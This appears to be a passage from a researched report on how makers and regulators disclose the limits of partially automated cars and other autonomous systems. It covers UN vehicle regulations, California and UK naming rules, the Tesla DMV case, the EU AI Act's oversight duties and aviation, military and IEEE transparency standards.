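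*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* offers a reason why steering might help drivers pay attention. Drivers who steer use their eyes to guide their hands, and automatic steering breaks this link. Consistent with this, another study in the NTSB's report found that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with newer systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with older systems from the same manufacturer. This evidence concerns engagement, not crashes. The benefit of steering is also lost in hands-free driving, which is BlueCruise's selling point.

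**Geofencing** suits limits that engineers can put on a map. Ford allows hands-free driving only on mapped motorways that meet its requirements for lane width and curvature, so drivers cannot use it at a junction with traffic lights, however much they trust it. The NTSB approves of this. But a map cannot show a car that broke down five minutes ago, and it may be out of date. The map in the Philadelphia car still had a limit of 55 mph where roadworks had reduced it to 45. The geofence also does not restrict BlueCruise's hands-on mode, which works on most roads with suitable lane markings.

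**Speed caps** would help even if the driver never looked up. From September 2029, a US standard will require emergency braking on most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The NTSB calculates that a car at 62 mph would have to start braking about 45 metres away. A car that started braking at the same distance at 74 mph would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. In a study of US crash data, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% for a 74 mph impact and below 1% for a 39 mph impact.

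These are calculations for future cars, not results from a trial of speed caps, but there is little doubt about the direction of the effect. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph and hands-on driving at up to 113 mph. A 65 mph cap would have kept the cruise control in the speed range where it responds to stationary vehicles it detects. At 45 mph, the Philadelphia driver could have had the Hyundai in view for nearly eight seconds instead of five. Ford's speed-limit control would not have guaranteed a lower speed, because drivers could leave it off or set it to allow 20 mph above the limit.

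These restrictions make partial automation less convenient, which is easier to justify if the technology does not make driving safer. An IIHS study of older Nissan and BMW models found that cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash avoidance features. Ford maintains that its technology is safer than unassisted driving when the driver pays attention. Both claims could be true if enough drivers fail to pay attention.

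### Being told that a limit applies now

The best defence of disclosure is that these drivers received only the weakest kind. A manual describes a limit in general, months before it matters. The chime eight seconds before the San Antonio crash signalled the driver to look at the road but gave no reason. Neither driver received a specific message such as "Stopped vehicle ahead, car will not brake", so the crashes cannot show that one would fail. The laboratory results on rare hazards suggest it might work, because a specific warning changes what the driver expects to see.

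The car must first detect the stopped vehicle, however. In Philadelphia, it did so too late for even a perfectly worded message to help.

Some limits depend on conditions that a car can identify much more easily. A car always measures its own speed, so it could display "Will not slow for stopped vehicles" whenever it exceeds 65 mph, without having to detect a hazard. On a road with a 70 mph limit, though, the message would be visible for most of the trip, and drivers would soon give it no more attention than they give the manual. The car might instead show the message only in roadworks, or in fast traffic on a dark road.

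Researchers and carmakers have also considered taking the driver's beliefs into account. *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), a European patent application, describes a way to assess the current risk that a driver expects more of the car than it can do. Such a system could stay silent when the driver already seems ready to act. A patent application is not evidence that the method works, and a driver's expectations are harder to measure than their gaze.

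The wording and placement of a message also matter. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* argues that in Level 2 driving, a warning may have to guide drivers' attention to a particular place as well as make them aware of a hazard. If a driver has been looking at a navigation screen, a sound from the direction of the stopped car could save them part of a second of searching.

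Telling drivers about the car's current capability can also make them less careful. In a doctoral thesis on how drivers anticipate traffic conflicts, He (2020) tested a display that combined takeover requests with information about the automation's capability. Drivers of automated vehicles anticipated conflicts less with this display, possibly because they relied on it to tell them when to act instead of watching for themselves. A version that added information about the surrounding traffic seemed to help them anticipate conflicts.

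In the earlier example of drivers looking away from the road, suppose a display marks the riskiest 1% of driving time, and half of all the dangerous stopped vehicles appear during that time. The risk of a look away in those periods is then about 1 in 14,400, 50 times the average. If drivers watched the road continuously during them and looked away as often as before the rest of the time, crashes among the 100,000 drivers would fall by half, from about 830 a year to 415. But if they took the absence of a warning as permission to look away twice as often at other times, crashes would return to 830.

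## Laws and standards that require limits to be disclosed

Ford did not tell BlueCruise drivers in its manual that the cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. Whether a maker may leave out such a limit depends on where it sells the car. Some laws require makers to tell drivers about limits before they set off, some require warnings while they are driving, and others require disclosure only to the authority that approves the vehicle. Marketing laws forbid makers to suggest that a machine has abilities it lacks.

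### Information before the first drive

The main international rule for partial automation is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. Under the regulation, manufacturers need an authority's approval for each type of vehicle. Besides the manual, they must offer drivers free information, in language that a non-technical audience can understand, about the system's "capabilities and limitations" and how the car behaves when it reaches a system boundary.

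A system boundary is a measurable limit within which the maker designed the system to help, or a condition that affects its ability to work as intended. Ford's 65 mph cut-off would probably count, since the car measures its speed and responds differently above 65 mph. But the regulation does not rank the limits by danger, so a maker could comply with a long document that puts the deadliest limit near the end. DeGuzman and Donmez's experiments suggest that a long list helps drivers little. UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor an approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material.

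California has a narrower rule. Since January 2023, section 24011.5 of the state's Vehicle Code has required sellers of new cars with partial automation to give the buyer a "distinct notice" that "clearly describes the functions and limitations of the feature". They must give this notice on delivery, or when a software update adds such a feature. The section does not mention updates that change the limits of a feature the car already has.

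The notice goes to the buyer or owner, who may not be the driver. The car in the Philadelphia crash, for example, was registered to someone other than its driver. The maker must supply recommended wording for the notice, as the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained to dealers in *Consumer Notices for Semiautonomous Vehicles* (2023), and the dealer hands the notice over. If the dealer forgets, the buyer doesn't get the notice, even though the maker has not broken the rule.

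### Warnings during the drive

Regulation 171 also requires the car to "aim to detect" the system's boundaries while the system is on. If the car identifies that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a controllable way. If it identifies that it is approaching one, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not specify in seconds.

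The words "aim to" weaken the duty. UNECE uses "shall" for requirements that a car must always meet, including in every relevant test, and "shall aim to" for those it may not always be able to meet. A car that fails to detect glare once has therefore not necessarily broken the rule on boundaries. UNECE also uses "shall be designed to" for requirements that assessors check mainly by examining the design, because performance is hard to test directly.

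The rules on inattention are much more precise. The table shows the latest times at which a car must respond to a driver who looks away and never looks back, and how far the car travels by then at 30 metres a second.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 150 metres |
| 8 seconds | Intensify the request, with sound or vibration | 240 metres |
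| 13 seconds | Instruct the driver to take control | 390 metres |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 540 metres |

An inspector can check these deadlines with a stopwatch, but meeting them would not have helped much in San Antonio. Ford's system already gave an alert after five seconds, and the 0.2-second glance that reset its timer is exactly the minimum that Regulation 171 allows. The requirement most relevant to that crash, that makers have "strategies" for repeated short looks away, is one of the vaguest because it sets no maximum number or total duration for those looks.

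For Level 3 cars, United Nations Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping focuses on the takeover request. According to a United Nations treaty record (2020), 57 parties apply the regulation. The display must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel, but explanatory text is optional, so a driver may learn that the car needs help without learning why. The car must also record whether a planned event, an unplanned event or a system failure led to the request, so an investigator could later learn more about the reason than the driver knew at the time.

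### Disclosure to the approval authority

Regulation 157 is at its firmest on what makers must declare to the authority. One such item is how far ahead the sensors can reliably detect a road user. For a top speed of 130 kilometres an hour (36.1 metres a second), the declared range must be at least 150 metres. The regulation assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared, so stopping takes

36.1² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 130 metres.

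The other 20 metres give the car about half a second to react. Testers then check that the car detects a road user at the declared distance or farther. If the maker declares 150 metres and the car first detects the test target at 135, the car fails. A pass is limited evidence, because a test target on a track may be easier to detect than a dark mattress at dusk. The maker must therefore also describe how the car handles conditions that shorten its range, for instance by slowing down.

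Regulation 171 requires the maker to document each declared limit that the car cannot detect, and to justify to the authority why failing to detect it does not make the system unsafe. For example, the maker of a camera-only system would have to explain what happens when glare hides a stopped vehicle and the software does not detect the glare either. This requirement could change. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists an April 2026 proposal to amend the paragraphs on system boundaries and on detecting inattentive drivers.

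The United States has no binding federal performance standard for partial automation. Makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it suspects a defect. The NTSB's recommendations for stricter rules are not binding. The US approach differs from Regulation 171 mainly in when regulators learn about a system's limits. In July 2026, after nine crashes, NHTSA asked Tesla about conditions that FSD cannot recognise. Under Regulation 171, an authority should receive that kind of information before it approves the car.

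Rules for cars that need no driver came later. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE adopted them on 24 June 2026. They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that countries with other systems, such as the United States, can also use. The second does not automatically become national law.

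Both texts require more than meeting a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the global regulation took about ten years to write and relies on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the maker must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor the vehicles after release.

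Suppose a maker argues that its driverless taxi is safe in heavy rain because it pulls over when rain cuts its sensor range below 80 metres. The safety case would need evidence that the taxi measures its range correctly, that 80 metres is enough at the speeds it drives, and that it can find somewhere safe to stop. An assessor can challenge each step, so a safety case is far more demanding than a paragraph in a manual. But two competent assessors may disagree, and the dispatcher who sends taxis out in the rain may never see the argument.

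In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules but calls them a starting point that does not settle whether the technology is safe.

### Names and advertisements

The impression a product's name gives customers can make warnings about its limits less effective. Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about a system's capabilities, limits or level of automation in their documentation and educational materials. Its introduction adds that manufacturers should not use marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

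Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve particular words and symbols for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and makes misusing them a crime. It is also a crime for a business to communicate in a way that is likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely without anyone monitoring it. The first rule is easy to enforce because officials can search advertisements for reserved words, but businesses can avoid it by inventing new ones. The second rule covers new words too, but people can disagree about whether a communication is likely to confuse users. The government consulted in 2025 on which terms to reserve.

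In April 2025, a few weeks after a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance crashed and killed three people, China's industry ministry summoned carmakers. It told them not to exaggerate, to state clearly what their systems could and could not do, and to fulfil their duty to inform users. According to press reports of the meeting, the ministry also told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements and to describe the features as assisted driving. Such an instruction can change advertising within days, much faster than a court case, which takes years.

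California's case against Tesla shows how long enforcement can take. The state's naming rule forbids language that would lead "a reasonable person to believe" that partial automation makes a car autonomous. Tesla's disputed advertising began in May 2021, before that rule took effect. The advertising used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates the department's accusations to November 2023. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found that the names were misleading and broke state law.

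The judge said the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would apply. In February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing. Tesla, which had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving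 (Supervised)", served no suspension.

Tesla sued the DMV that month to have the order reversed and to regain the right to use both names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). The company argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they do not make the car autonomous.

The dispute is about whether an accurate disclaimer can correct a misleading name. As written, California's current law treats the two separately, so providing a proper notice does not excuse a misleading name. The AutonoDrive experiment gives that approach some support, because telling people the limits did not cancel the effect of an optimistic name and introduction. Tesla's argument is stronger for buyers who read the statements carefully, but nobody has measured how many did.

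In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that owners seeking compensation could not sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the reason was a lack of proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether the statement was false. Buyers suing together may have to show what each of them read, whereas a regulator can act against a name that everyone sees.

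### The EU's general AI law

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest disclosure duties, although they do not yet apply. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must describe the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance", including its expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it.

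Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its "capacities and limitations", watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore requires more than a manual. For example, a control room might use AI to balance an electricity network, with instructions stating that forecasts become unreliable during storms. If the night shift has had no training and cannot switch to manual control, the provider may have satisfied Article 13, but nobody can exercise the oversight that Article 14 is meant to secure.

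Even an overseer with the training and authority to step in may lack the time, and a stop button is of little use to someone who has only five seconds to respond. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over.

The duties were originally set to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as managing road traffic or electricity supply. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws.

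Most of the machines discussed so far will not come directly under Articles 13 and 14 even then. Cars and aircraft remain under their own approval laws, and the Act only requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. Military systems are outside the Act altogether. A carmaker therefore has to look mainly to the UN regulations, and an aircraft maker to the aviation regulator.

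### Aircraft, ships and weapons

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what pilots and air traffic controllers should learn from an AI system. Its 2024 guidance defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable and relevant information" about how the system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The guidance distinguishes explanations that people use during operation from those that engineers and investigators use before or after it. For example, a pilot may need only "Diversion advised: crosswind above limit", while an investigator needs the wind readings and the software's calculations.

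Under the guidance, a system should also tell its users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act. In November 2025 EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI for comment. "Suitable" detail and timing are matters of judgement, but EASA could test them by recording whether crews respond correctly in a simulator. Such a test might have exposed Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to MCAS within about four seconds.

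Fewer rules cover autonomous ships. In 2025, Saghafian and colleagues described a "regulatory vacuum" for people who oversee vessels from shore, which extends to the legal basis on which they may intervene.

For weapons, the January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's internal policy, Directive 3000.09, requires training and procedures that enable operators and commanders to understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic operating conditions. The controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and show the system's status. These requirements address a gap in the Patriot crews' training, which covered little about false alarms. Whether they close that gap depends on what instructors count as realistic, because crews would again learn the wrong lesson from exercises with 40 missiles and no friendly aircraft.

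The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend a base against missile attack under human supervision, such as Patriot, do not need this approval, but the duty to train operators still applies. Because the directive is a policy, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

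### Grading a robot for different audiences

All these rules ask whether somebody has disclosed enough. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, instead grades how transparent an autonomous system is. It sets levels from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Take a robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. For the nurses who use it, the levels would look roughly like this:

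| Level | What the nurse gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and examples of how the robot behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training, such as practice with a simulated robot |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?", such as "Stopped because a bed is blocking the corridor" |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if the lift were out of order?", such as "Wait five minutes, then call a porter" |
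| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the nurse and the situation |

The same robot can have different grades for different people, which a single overall grade would hide. It might reach level 4 for nurses but only level 0 for investigators if it keeps no record of its decisions. If it delivered the wrong drug, the hospital could not reconstruct what had happened, even though the nurse could ask the robot about hypothetical lifts.

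The standard does not set the level a particular robot needs. A higher level is not always better, since continuous explanations could distract a nurse who is treating a patient. Level 4 is the most relevant to capability limits, because the nurse can ask about a situation before it arises. At level 3, the robot might explain every stop correctly without anyone learning that it cannot detect a wet floor. An assessor can easily confirm that the robot has an answer for each question, but checking that the answers are true takes experiments, such as switching off the lift and seeing whether the robot calls a porter.

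### Which duties can fail a test

A rule is easiest to enforce when an outsider can test whether the machine complies. The duties described above differ greatly in how testable they are.

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a detection range (Regulation 157) | Measure it on a track | Real hazards may be harder to detect than test targets |
| Alert an inattentive driver within 5 seconds (Regulation 171) | Time it | The driver takes many shorter looks away |
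| "Aim to detect" system boundaries (Regulation 171) | Try a sample of conditions | A miss may not count as a breach |
| Present a safety case (global rules on automated driving) | Challenge the argument and evidence | Assessors disagree or overlook a hazard |
| Avoid misleading names (California, Britain) | Survey what people infer from the name | A court may need years to decide |
| Describe "limitations" (Regulation 171, California, AI Act) | Read the text for errors and omissions | Nobody reads or understands it |

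The last duty is the only one that a paragraph in a manual can satisfy. It is still useful because regulators and courts can compare a written limit with the machine's behaviour, and a maker that left out a cut-off like Ford's would have broken a clear promise to list it. But this checks only the document, and the driver could know no more than before. Article 14 of the AI Act and Directive 3000.09 address this more directly by making the operator's understanding the goal, though neither sets a score that operators must reach.

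A regulator could set a pass mark for makers' notices. Suppose 200 new owners receive a notice, drive the car for a week, and then say whether the car will brake for a stopped vehicle when travelling at 70 mph. If the pass mark is 90% and 190 owners answer correctly, the true share is probably between 91% and 97%, so the notice passes. If only 80 answer correctly, the maker has to rewrite the notice or change the car. Ford's 2019 road test shows that makers can already collect such results, but the law did not require Ford to reach a particular score before it sold the system.
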